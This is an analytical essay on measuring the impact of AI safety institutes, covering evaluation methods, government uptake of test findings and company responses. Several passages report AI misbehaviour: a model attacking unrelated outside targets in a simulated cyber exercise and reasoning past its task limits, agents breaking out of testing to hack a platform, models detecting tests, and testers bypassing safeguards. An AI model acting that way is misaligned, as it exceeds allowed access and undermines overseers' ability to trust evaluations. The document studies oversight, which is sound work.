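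Mayne also distinguished what a programme controls from what it influences directly and what it influences only at a distance. An institute controls its tests, directly influences the developers it talks to, and distantly influences criminals. Under ILAC's brief, a reviewer can stop early if earlier research has established the remaining steps. For example, a clinic that can show it gave a vaccine doesn't have to prove again that the vaccine produces immunity. No such research exists for AI testing. Still, good evidence that an institute caused a developer to fix a dangerous vulnerability would be useful, even if reviewers had to assume that the fix led to fewer attacks.

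Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, reviewed more than two decades of writing on the method and found repeated complaints that it takes a lot of time and skill. They quote two practitioners who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". They also want quality standards for the method, which suggests that a study called a contribution analysis isn't necessarily a good one. A review of an institute would do better to examine three important claims thoroughly than to cover all ten achievements in a year-end blog post.

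According to the World Bank's guidance, reviewers move back and forth between theory and evidence, and by the end the original theory has become an explanation of what happened. This is a sensible way to learn, but a reviewer who can keep revising the theory may end up with one that no evidence could contradict, especially if the institute is paying for the review. As a partial safeguard, the UK government recommends publishing the plan before collecting data on outcomes and then explaining every change to it. The guidance also advises against contribution analysis where a programme's delivery or results vary widely. An institute's tests vary that widely, so an average across all of them would mean little, and it is more promising to examine cases one at a time.

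### Tracing one delayed release

Process tracing is a method for studying single cases. A reviewer works out what evidence each possible explanation would have left behind, then looks for it. According to a summary by the social scientist James Mahoney on BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods, process tracing can help establish that the supposed cause happened, that the outcome happened, and that the one led to the other. Establishing the last of these takes the most work.

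Everything in the following case is invented. An institute claims that its report delayed the release of a new model by three weeks.

The claim is too vague to test. TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing for people who review higher education programmes, stresses that hypotheses must be very specific, often more specific than an ordinary theory of change. A better version would be: "On 20 May the institute told the company how to get round the model's safeguards on toxins. Because of this, the company's release committee moved the launch from 3 June to 24 June, and engineers used the time to fix the safeguards." The reviewer also writes down rival explanations, such as that the company was short of computing power, wanted to avoid launching in the same week as a competitor, or had found the problem itself.

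Next, the reviewer traces the chain of events. The World Bank's evaluators want a theory that follows each interaction between the programme and the result, so the reviewer has to name who at the company read the report and who took it to the committee, and find out what the committee decided and what the engineers did. The reviewer puts all this on a timeline, along with anything else that might have affected the launch.

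Evaluators then test the claim against evidence, and the tests differ in strength. A true claim must pass a hoop test, so failing one rules the claim out, but passing doesn't prove much. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the claim, while failing one weakens it only slightly, because such evidence is often missing even when the claim is true. Other clues, called straws in the wind, only slightly raise or lower confidence in the claim.

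| Evidence the reviewer looks for | Kind of test | If found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report reached the company before it changed the date | Hoop | Claim survives | Claim is false |
| Engineers changed the toxin safeguard before 24 June | Hoop | Claim survives | Claim is almost certainly false |
| Committee minutes give the report as the reason | Smoking gun | Strong support | Slightly weaker claim |
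| An executive praised the institute that month | Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt |

Some reviewers put rough probabilities on these tests. Suppose a reviewer first gives the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true. The company got the report before it changed the date, which would always be so if the claim were true and might be so 60 per cent of the time if it were false, so the chance rises to about 42 per cent. The reviewer then asks for the minutes. Suppose minutes naming the report would turn up in 30 per cent of cases if the claim were true, since committees rarely write such things down, and in 2 per cent if it were false. Finding them would raise the chance from 42 to 91 per cent, while not finding them would lower it only to 34 per cent. The figures are guesses, but setting them out in advance makes it harder for the reviewer to decide afterwards that whatever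 turned up was decisive.

Evaluators also have to test the rival explanations. If the missing computing power arrived on 25 May and the company still waited a month, the shortage can't explain the whole delay, though it might explain part of it. Similarly, if a company delayed for three weeks but would have needed two anyway, the institute's report caused only one week of the delay. More than one explanation can be true, so the right finding may be that the report contributed to the delay.

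A company's public statement that it delayed a product to work with the government on safety is weak evidence at best that an institute caused the delay, because the company may prefer that explanation to admitting the product wasn't ready. Private messages that staff wrote before anyone thought of a press release are much stronger evidence, but a reviewer can only see them if the company agrees.

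The method has worked on claims of this kind. The Centre for Development Impact, or CDI (2015), drew its examples from a review of a campaign for universal health care, which, like an institute, had to persuade others. However, showing that one report delayed one model would not show that reports usually delay models, and institutes will suggest their most successful cases for study. A reviewer should therefore choose some cases at random, including ones where nothing seems to have happened.

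### When chance supplies the comparison

Sometimes events create an unplanned comparison, which reviewers call a natural experiment. It works only if whatever cut some people off from the programme had no other effect on the results. Comparing a model that testers lost access to with other models would be useless if they lost access because the model was unusually dangerous, but it might be fair if the cause was a quarrel between governments. That is why the 17-day break in the UK institute's access in autumn 2026 is a possible natural experiment.

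If an institute tested every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a reviewer could estimate the effect of testing by comparing models just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. The UK government notes that this design needs many observations, but only a handful of models would fall near any threshold.

Nobody can schedule a natural experiment, but according to the guidance, it is sometimes possible to prepare for one. An institute could decide now which safeguards to measure before and after the next interruption in access, so that it already has the earlier measurements when access stops.

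### After one year, three years and ten

In an institute's first year, a reviewer can see whether it hired the people it needed, got access to models in time to test them properly, and reported its findings to someone able to act. Retests can show within weeks whether a particular repair holds. None of this requires estimating what would have happened without the institute, because the question is only whether it is doing its job.

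The UK and US institutes completed their third year in November 2026, so there should now be enough cases to trace several from beginning to end. Reviewers can also check whether developers keep fixing the same kind of weakness, which would suggest that they repair individual faults without learning from them. The UK government's guidance associates simple before-and-after comparisons with programmes that expect results in one to three years, in a stable setting, with few other explanations for any change. The institutes have existed long enough to meet the first condition, but AI is changing too much to meet the second.

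Ten years might be long enough to learn something about actual harm, such as whether crimes that use AI grew more slowly than experts had forecast. But a verdict in 2033 would mostly concern models that companies had retired long before. It might help a government decide whether such institutes are worth having, but it would come too late for the first decision British ministers face, because their original funding promise runs only to the end of this decade. The UK government suggests studying similar past schemes to fill gaps like this. Air accident investigators would be a natural comparison, because they can recommend changes but not order them.

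One could argue from this that reviews should wait. Early reviews tend to measure whatever is easy to count, and staff soon learn to produce more of it. Reviews also take time from technical staff who are hard to replace, which matters a lot to an institute as small as the American one.

Waiting for proof leaves public spending unexamined. If the first review came after ten years, the UK institute would already have spent £660 million, at £66 million a year. The UK government's rule is that every policy, programme and project should have a "proportionate" review, in which the effort matches what is at stake. It also holds that findings are most likely to influence decisions while a programme is still running. Keeping reviews proportionate would also partly address the objection about staff time. Tracing three cases a year would take a small team some months, and the reviewers would do most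 of the work.

Much of the evidence of what an institute caused won't last. The department that founded the UK institute no longer exists, and the engineers who could explain why a launch slipped in 2026 may work for a rival by 2028. A company can make a sealed list of the weaknesses it already knows about only before it reads the institute's report, so nobody can create that list in 2033.

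## Do governments act on what the institutes find?

When DSIT founded the UK institute in 2023, it expected test results to inform regulation. Checking whether they have is hard. A minister might drop a plan because of a test, change their mind about what is dangerous after a briefing, or quote the test to defend an existing policy. A search of official papers would find the institute's name in all three cases, so it couldn't show which had happened.

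### Three uses of a finding

The American scholar Carol Weiss distinguished these cases in a 1979 article that described seven models of how policymakers use research. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises all seven. In her problem-solving model, research helps officials make a particular decision, which later writers call instrumental use. In her enlightenment model, research gradually changes how people think about an issue, often without a traceable effect on any one decision. This is conceptual use. Her political and tactical models cover symbolic use, where people who have already taken a side use research to support it, or an agency points to its research to deflect criticism.

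Weiss thought instrumental use was rare and mostly confined to narrow, low-level decisions because it requires so many conditions. Someone must have a well-defined decision and the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive while the decision is still open, and not conflict with strong political interests. Tests of AI models meet some of these conditions better than most social research does, since a model's release has a date and a weakness in it is fairly concrete. They meet the conditions much less well when the decision is whether to pass a law.

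Weiss believed most research worked by enlightenment. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". An institute that has influenced few decisions could therefore still be having an effect. But Weiss also warned that wrong ideas spread in the same way as sound ones. An institute could score very well on conceptual use because an alarming but mistaken test result changed how ministers thought about AI.

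Each use needs its own indicator:

| Use | Indicator | Where a reviewer would look |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Decisions, guidance or legal clauses that changed after a finding arrived | Dated drafts from before and after; interviews with the drafters |
| Conceptual | Change in what officials name as the main risks, and how many trace the change to the institute | The same questions to the same officials each year; risk registers |
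| Symbolic | Share of official mentions that defend a policy ministers had already announced | Parliamentary answers and speeches, set against the dates of decisions |

Counting how often governments cite an institute's work doesn't separate citing its findings from acting on them. In April 2026, an MP asked what ministers thought of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI, and that the institute's findings had changed some of the models it tested. He cited the institute's work but declined to say that anyone should require such work. A citation count would treat his answer the same as a safety code that officials had rewritten because of a test.

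The count also misses influence that goes uncited, as when an official worries about AI agents because of a briefing two years ago. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reports that many researchers want different definitions of "use" for different purposes, which seems right here. A finance ministry deciding on an institute's budget would care mostly about instrumental use, while a historian of AI policy might care more about conceptual use.

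### The advice after the Mythos and Fable tests

The best British candidate for instrumental use involves two Anthropic models. Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so Anthropic shared it only with selected partners. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, made for general use. On 16 June 2026, a minister told the Lords that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because of the risks, particularly from Mythos, the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its cyber defence agency, to advise companies and regulators on what to do. The NCSC had also published guidance with the institute on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI.

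Officials tested the models and gave advice, but it is unclear how much of the advice came from the tests. Ministers had already warned businesses about frontier AI in an open letter that spring. According to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, a minister had also written to the heads of more than 180 leading firms, asking them to sign a pledge on basic cyber security. The minister in the Lords said that many of the basic precautions also reduce the threat from the new models. The government could have recommended those precautions without testing anything.

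Officials may still have learned from the tests how urgent the problem was, or which of the usual precautions would fail. A reviewer could check by comparing the NCSC's drafts from before and after the results arrived. If the drafters moved a precaution to the top of the list the day after reading a test report, that would be strong evidence that the report influenced them.

The institute's influence is harder to trace in decisions further removed from its work. In November 2026 the Bank of England and the financial regulators consulted on guidance about cyber attacks that use AI. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), the guidance would add no new rules but would use an NCSC framework as a key benchmark for judging firms. The institute may have influenced this, since it works with the NCSC. But the regulators drew on lessons from incidents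 and their own supervision of firms, and they might well have written the same guidance without the institute.

The government does publish results for other work of this kind. Narayan (2026) reported to Parliament in October, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. The Government Cyber Unit ran those programmes, not the institute. A similar figure for the advice after Mythos, such as how many recipient firms changed their defences, would be far more informative than the fact that the government gave it.

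In the same Lords exchange, a peer raised a finding that ministers seem not to have acted on. The peer said the institute had found ways round the guardrails of both models before launch, including some that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 regardless. The minister confirmed the tests but neither confirmed nor denied what they had found. Asked to give the institute the power to delay or prevent a launch, the minister replied that regulators in each sector were best placed to know the risks. If the peer was right, the institute produced a clear finding in time, but the government had no legal means of its own to stop the launch.

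### No new powers and no AI bill

Ministers have given much the same reply since 2025. Clark didn't say yes or no when she answered the question about statutory powers in July that year. When Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked a similar question about binding regulatory functions in October, she pointed to existing law on data protection, competition and equality, and offered nothing new for the institute.

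By early December 2026 the UK government had still not announced a general AI bill. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the government's planned legislation, contained 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plans for further AI regulation among them, although one bill would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new AI products. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) also noted the omission. The change of prime minister that summer made no difference, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI bill, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

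Ministers took a smaller step in October, when Narayan said the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services such as energy and health, could cover AI. He also said the institute was helping to plan the response to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

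Within about two weeks, the government proposed a new clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, described it more narrowly in *Cyber security*, a late-November opinion piece, as a power to gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

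The institute probably deserves little credit for this clause. Miller wrote that most people see it as a response to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That incident seems to have influenced Parliament more than any test result had.

Still, the institute's earlier work may have had some influence. It had published research on "cheating", in which a model pursues its task by means the rules forbid or goes outside the task, and had suggested that more capable models might cheat in ways harder to detect. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) lists such behaviour among the reasons for recent calls to slow AI development. That looks like conceptual use, though people who had never heard of the research would have learned the same thing from the Hugging Face incident.

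Some peers wanted the institute to have statutory powers, and Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers have been less keen. In August the AI minister, Narayan, told Reuters that he would consider a law forcing companies to submit to tests before release if that became the best way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. But in December, after the head of MI6 suggested that developers must allow independent tests, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a law. He argued that the leading models come from the US and China and that a British law might simply cut off the UK's access to them, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

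### What the Prime Minister took from the institute

The strongest evidence of conceptual use comes from the top of government. In early December Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street said that he had formed this view from conversations with the institute and with the leaders of AI companies. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement on four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks.

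It isn't clear how much of this was the institute's doing. Burnham had spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and either of them could have persuaded him. The government was also dealing with what he called an "AI-enabled" cyber attack on its welfare department. A reviewer would want to know what Burnham thought about self-improving AI before the institute briefed him, and what he asked for afterwards.

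Burnham also used the institute's advice symbolically. He asked the institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him, so a letter that may have changed his mind also helped him justify his announcement to the public. Weiss's categories can overlap, and it is good for a prime minister to show voters the evidence behind a decision. But outsiders can infer very little about the letter's influence from its publication, because he would have wanted it published whether or not it changed his mind.

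### The US review of new models

The US government has acted much more forcefully than the British one, but it is hard to tell what part the US institute played. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by blocking the models for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says that the order came in an unpublished letter, and that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

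The order may not be a case of instrumental use, even though the institute belongs to the Commerce Department, because published accounts trace it to Amazon. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* says that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyber vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said that it rested on no formal testing process. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cyber security firm, thought that such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. An institute is meant to help resolve disagreements like this. The US institute could strongly claim to have influenced the outcome if it examined Amazon's finding or checked the new safeguards before the department relented. That is hard to establish, because the department acted by letter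 and published nothing in the government's official journal.

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a review of new models. It told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber skills and then design a scheme under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government would get access for up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that Section 3(c) of the order rules out mandatory licensing, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the scheme "voluntary" in name only.

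The public cannot tell what the US institute does in this review. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, had the job of designing the scheme, and that the White House decided to keep it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the scheme covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

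Under the order, the US institute does not seem to be in charge, although it may well do some of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had let it test their models before release since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, wanted the government to build on that by having developers show the US institute any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, without a new law. The president instead assigned the design of the review to the security agencies. A reported plan would move three of the US institute's senior officials to the White House. The White House may want their expertise for the review, or the work may be leaving the institute along with them.

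De Mooy proposes that the government publish the level of ability that triggers a review. The US has for decades published the technical thresholds that trigger its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping officials' methods of assessment classified. Publishing the level for reviews would also help measure uptake, because outsiders could at least count the models that crossed it and see which came out late or with restrictions. They still wouldn't know whose tests had led to each decision unless officials said so.

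The US institute's most visible findings concern Chinese models. In May it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, and it found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. National Law Review used both results in advice to companies choosing between American and Chinese AI, but that is use by businesses rather than government. Officials in Washington can easily use findings like these symbolically, to support policies they already favor. One who wants to restrict Chinese AI can cite the models' progress as a threat, and one who wants to relax the controls on American companies can cite the same gap as reassurance.

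### The EU, where one office can test and enforce

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act itself, so it can act on a finding without persuading a minister. According to ITPro, parts of the Act that took effect around the start of August 2026 require companies to test their models and be more open about them. This makes instrumental use easier to observe, because a reviewer could count the office's formal requests, orders and penalties and check how many began with its own tests.

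The number of orders would be hard to interpret, and four months is too soon to try. Few orders might mean that the office is timid, or that companies fix problems early because they know it could act. An office that both tests and enforces may also be tempted to look for evidence that supports a case it has already opened. The British and American institutes have less reason to do that because they don't bring cases.

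The EU provides a rough check on Reynolds's fear that the UK would lose access to models if it passed a law. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK, which had no AI law, and 11 per cent in the EU. If the EU's stricter law explained the whole difference, it would account for four releases in every hundred. These figures cover releases to customers, and companies might react differently to a law requiring them to give officials unreleased models. Reynolds could be right about such a law, but the figures make an exodus of developers look less likely.

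### Whose failure is it when no law follows?

One could argue that the UK institute has failed because the UK still has no AI law, and advice is only worth paying for if it changes decisions. DSIT said that the institute's findings would inform regulation. The institute has had three years and a large budget, but ministers still rely on the regulators that existed before it.

But ministers have to weigh things that no test can settle. Reynolds's objection is about access to foreign models and rivalry between the US and China, so it would stand even if the institute proved that every frontier model is dangerous. In Weiss's terms, the decision does not depend mainly on information, and it affects strong political interests. It would also be unwise to reward an institute for new laws, because its staff would have a reason to exaggerate the dangers they find. Ministers who suspected this would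 rightly stop trusting the results.

This defence can excuse too much, since an institute might also be ignored because its reports arrive late or nobody outside the field can follow them. It also leaves out how ministers use the institute in arguments about legislation. In April, and again in the Lords on 16 June, ministers responded to calls for regulation partly by praising it. This resembles what Weiss describes, an agency using research to deflect criticism. If that is what ministers were doing, the institute's good reputation may have made a law slightly less likely.

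Perhaps ministers sincerely believe that voluntary testing works better, and their conduct in the autumn is some evidence that they do. When the institute lost access to new models, ministers raised this with the companies and the US government, at a gathering of AI developers in Scotland and again at the United Nations in New York. Governments don't usually do that for research they think is only for show, although they might do it for prestige.

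The fairest approach is to hold the institute responsible for delivering findings and ministers for answering them. The institute could keep a log of every serious warning, recording the date, who received it, what the institute recommended, and what the recipient decided and why. Much of the log would have to stay secret, but a reviewer with security clearance could read it. The alleged weaknesses in Fable 5 would be a good entry to check first. If the institute told ministers about them before the launch, the log should show who decided that a warning to businesses was enough.

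## Do AI companies change what they do?

An AI company can act on a test result without waiting for a minister or a new law. Its engineers can repair a safeguard the same day, and its managers can postpone a launch. An institute's influence on companies should therefore be easier to observe than its influence on policy. In one way it is, because developers publish a long document called a system card with each major model, describing how they and others tested it. But they write much less about what they changed afterwards or who prompted the change.

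### What each action costs a company

Reviewers can learn more from a company's action when the company gives up more to take it. Signing a testing agreement means giving up almost nothing. Sharing an unreleased model carries some risk of leaks, and a long testing period can delay a launch.

Repairing a safeguard can drive away customers if the model then refuses more harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model, with its safeguards on, by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. A company that accepts that trade-off because an institute asked it to has made a change that costs it money.

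| Indicator, weakest first | What the company gives up | What is public, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | Almost nothing | Names of the companies, few of the terms |
| Models shared before release | Some secrecy | Totals and some names, no full list |
| Days allowed for testing | Time before launch | Almost nothing about the institutes |
| Weaknesses reported | Possible embarrassment | Vague totals and a few described cases |
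| Weaknesses fixed | Engineers' time, some customers | Single cases, no overall rate |
| Releases changed or delayed | Revenue, perhaps a lead over rivals | Several cases, none clearly due to an institute's test |

Agreements with companies are the easiest evidence to count. In May 2026 the US institute reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of five leading developers. But five weeks later, when the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to restrict two models, it used export controls, so the institute's agreement with Anthropic evidently didn't give the department the control it wanted.

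The number of days testers get with a model deserves more attention than it receives. Apollo Research, a private testing firm, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. It saw little misbehaviour but warned that this was weak evidence, partly because the time was short and partly because the model often identified the situation as a possible test. OpenAI published that warning in the system card but did not state how many days the UK institute had for its own pre-release testing.

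Three days would be too few for some of the institute's work. In one of its simulated cyber attacks, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers with 72 hours could run that exercise once, with several copies in parallel, but would not have time to repeat it if they found a mistake in the set-up, and in this case there was one.

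### Joint tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

The clearest recorded case of a company fixing a problem found by an institute is from 2025. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of a post by OpenAI, describes security weaknesses that the US institute reported to the company. An attack built to demonstrate the weaknesses worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

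The speed of the fix is good evidence that the report caused it. If OpenAI had already been working on a fix, it would have had to finish by coincidence the day after the report arrived. Reviewers still can't tell whether OpenAI's own testers would have found the same weaknesses a month later, which is also the problem in the invented example of the 40 weaknesses.

The UK institute's part of that collaboration was slower and probably went deeper. From May 2025 its testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave them non-public resources and specially configured versions of the two systems, and the teams met roughly once a week. This access helped the testers find failures that outside attackers would have found harder to reproduce.

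The testers' privileged access is a strength of the work, but it is also a reason to read the total number of weaknesses found with care. A weakness that only a privileged tester could find is less urgent than one a determined customer could find, though it still matters because criminals become more skilled and inside information leaks. A useful record would include, for each weakness, whether someone with ordinary access could have exploited it.

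The government has made a broader claim about Anthropic. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had identified "a large number" of weaknesses which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, 2026). He was answering a question about how the institute learns of incidents in critical infrastructure. He gave no count and didn't separate the two companies, so his answer doesn't show whether one fixes a larger share of the weaknesses reported to it than the other.

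Companies may already have the data to calculate what share of the jailbreaks found by institutes still work. OpenAI wrote that it retested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing and found no material loss of protection. It would only need to mark which of those jailbreaks came from an institute and publish the share that still worked, which it could do without revealing the testers' methods.

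Even that figure would not show how much the institutes add. On a fixed set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 per cent. The older model scored so low partly because OpenAI's attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. But the improvement is large, and OpenAI attributes it to its own training methods. One part of its automated attacks on Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. A company that tests itself on this scale probably leaves fewer weaknesses for an institute to find, although those that remain may be the hardest to spot.

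OpenAI can also use other outside testers. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards before release, with more information than an ordinary customer gets, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. If the UK institute had declined to test biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI might have hired someone else. This lowers the institute's likely contribution, but a paid contractor cannot fully replace a public body that can also warn ministers.

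### An unflattering result in a company's own document

Sometimes a company changes what it discloses. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK institute built a new test of whether the model would stay within bounds. It gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident, and checked whether the model attacked outsiders unrelated to the task.

Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute also read the model's private reasoning and found that Astra often considered the limits of its task and went past them anyway. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave better or worse with real targets.

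OpenAI published all this in the system card, under the institute's name, on the day it released the model. A company that wanted only praise would have left it out. The gap between 60 and 2 also suggests that customers should tell the model plainly what is off limits.

However, OpenAI's account of the test does not mention any change to the model in response. When the card came out, the institute was still running experiments on how much the model's suspicions mattered, so OpenAI launched the model without waiting for the results. OpenAI did begin monitoring Astra for misbehaviour when customers use it, but it attributed this to its own experience of using the model internally.

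### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which links levels of dangerous ability to protections. "Critical" is the highest level for cyber security. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or invent and carry out a complete attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI began the rating process itself. Before releasing Astra, it announced that the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating on 3 September 2026, the first time an OpenAI model had received it. By then the company had tightened its internal security, encrypted stored versions of the model and required a safety test before staff could use it. So the rating did change what OpenAI did, at some expense.

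The rating rested on public and private benchmarks, work by OpenAI's own experts, and tests by Irregular, a private security laboratory. The UK institute (AISI) published its cyber results for the model on 1 December, 89 days after the rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the institute's hardest simulated company network. AISI built the network in consultation with the NCSC and did not plant a way in.

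GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the behaviour of the two Astra models supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare (*2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*).

The institute cautioned that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no human security team was defending the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The test therefore measured what the models could do once they had some access, and is weaker evidence of whether they could break in from outside.

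The report arrived 89 days after the cyber rating, so it cannot have caused the rating. The institute might have influenced OpenAI privately before September, but OpenAI didn't list the institute among the rating's sources.

Corroboration still has some value. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are the targets that matter for the definition of Critical. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra defeat a hardened browser and operating system. The institute's result is independent evidence on whether Astra can defeat hardened targets, though it comes from a simulated network without defenders, which is an imperfect substitute for a well-guarded one.

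The institute's test was also much harder to learn in advance than a public benchmark, because it used a new, unpublished network with no planted attack route. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark was inflated because the model had learned about old flaws during training. The institute can also use its own tests to compare generations of models. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 completed an easier simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

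An outside check would be useful even if OpenAI were honest, because it has reasons to err in both directions. A lower rating would let it avoid some costly protections, while a higher one would make its product look more powerful. But both models in the December report came from OpenAI, so nobody can yet use the results to check whether other developers rate their own models as strictly. The institute expects to test those developers' models on the network later.

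The quickest response came from outside the AI industry, when the NCSC used the results the same day to tell British organisations to revisit their assessments of cyber risk. A later decision by OpenAI would be better evidence of influence on the company. If its next system card relied on the institute's network to set a rating, a reviewer could point to a judgement that would have been different without the network.

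### Who gets a launch changed?

Companies changed releases in 2026, sometimes because a government asked. In June, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". A source told Axios that OpenAI had kept the White House informed about what GPT-5.6 could do.

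That is the kind of costly action a reviewer looks for, but the known pressure came from the White House. The US institute may have supplied some of the evidence, but unless officials say so, counting changed launches would credit the institute with the effect of presidential power. The same problem applies to restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their most sensitive systems. The White House called participation voluntary.

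The best-known allegation in the UK, made by a peer in the Lords, concerns Anthropic's decision to go ahead with the launch of Fable 5. Even if the peer was right, Anthropic may have had good reasons to launch, for example if the weaknesses were minor or already fixed. Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing when it fixed each weakness.

### How the UK lost access and got it back

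On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and did not give it to the UK institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism among American companies.

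Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested. The government emphasised this in its reply to the press, as did Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Indian newspaper Mint reported that he acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 but wrote that its relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". Anthropic said it had not singled out the British, because only a set of American organisations had the model.

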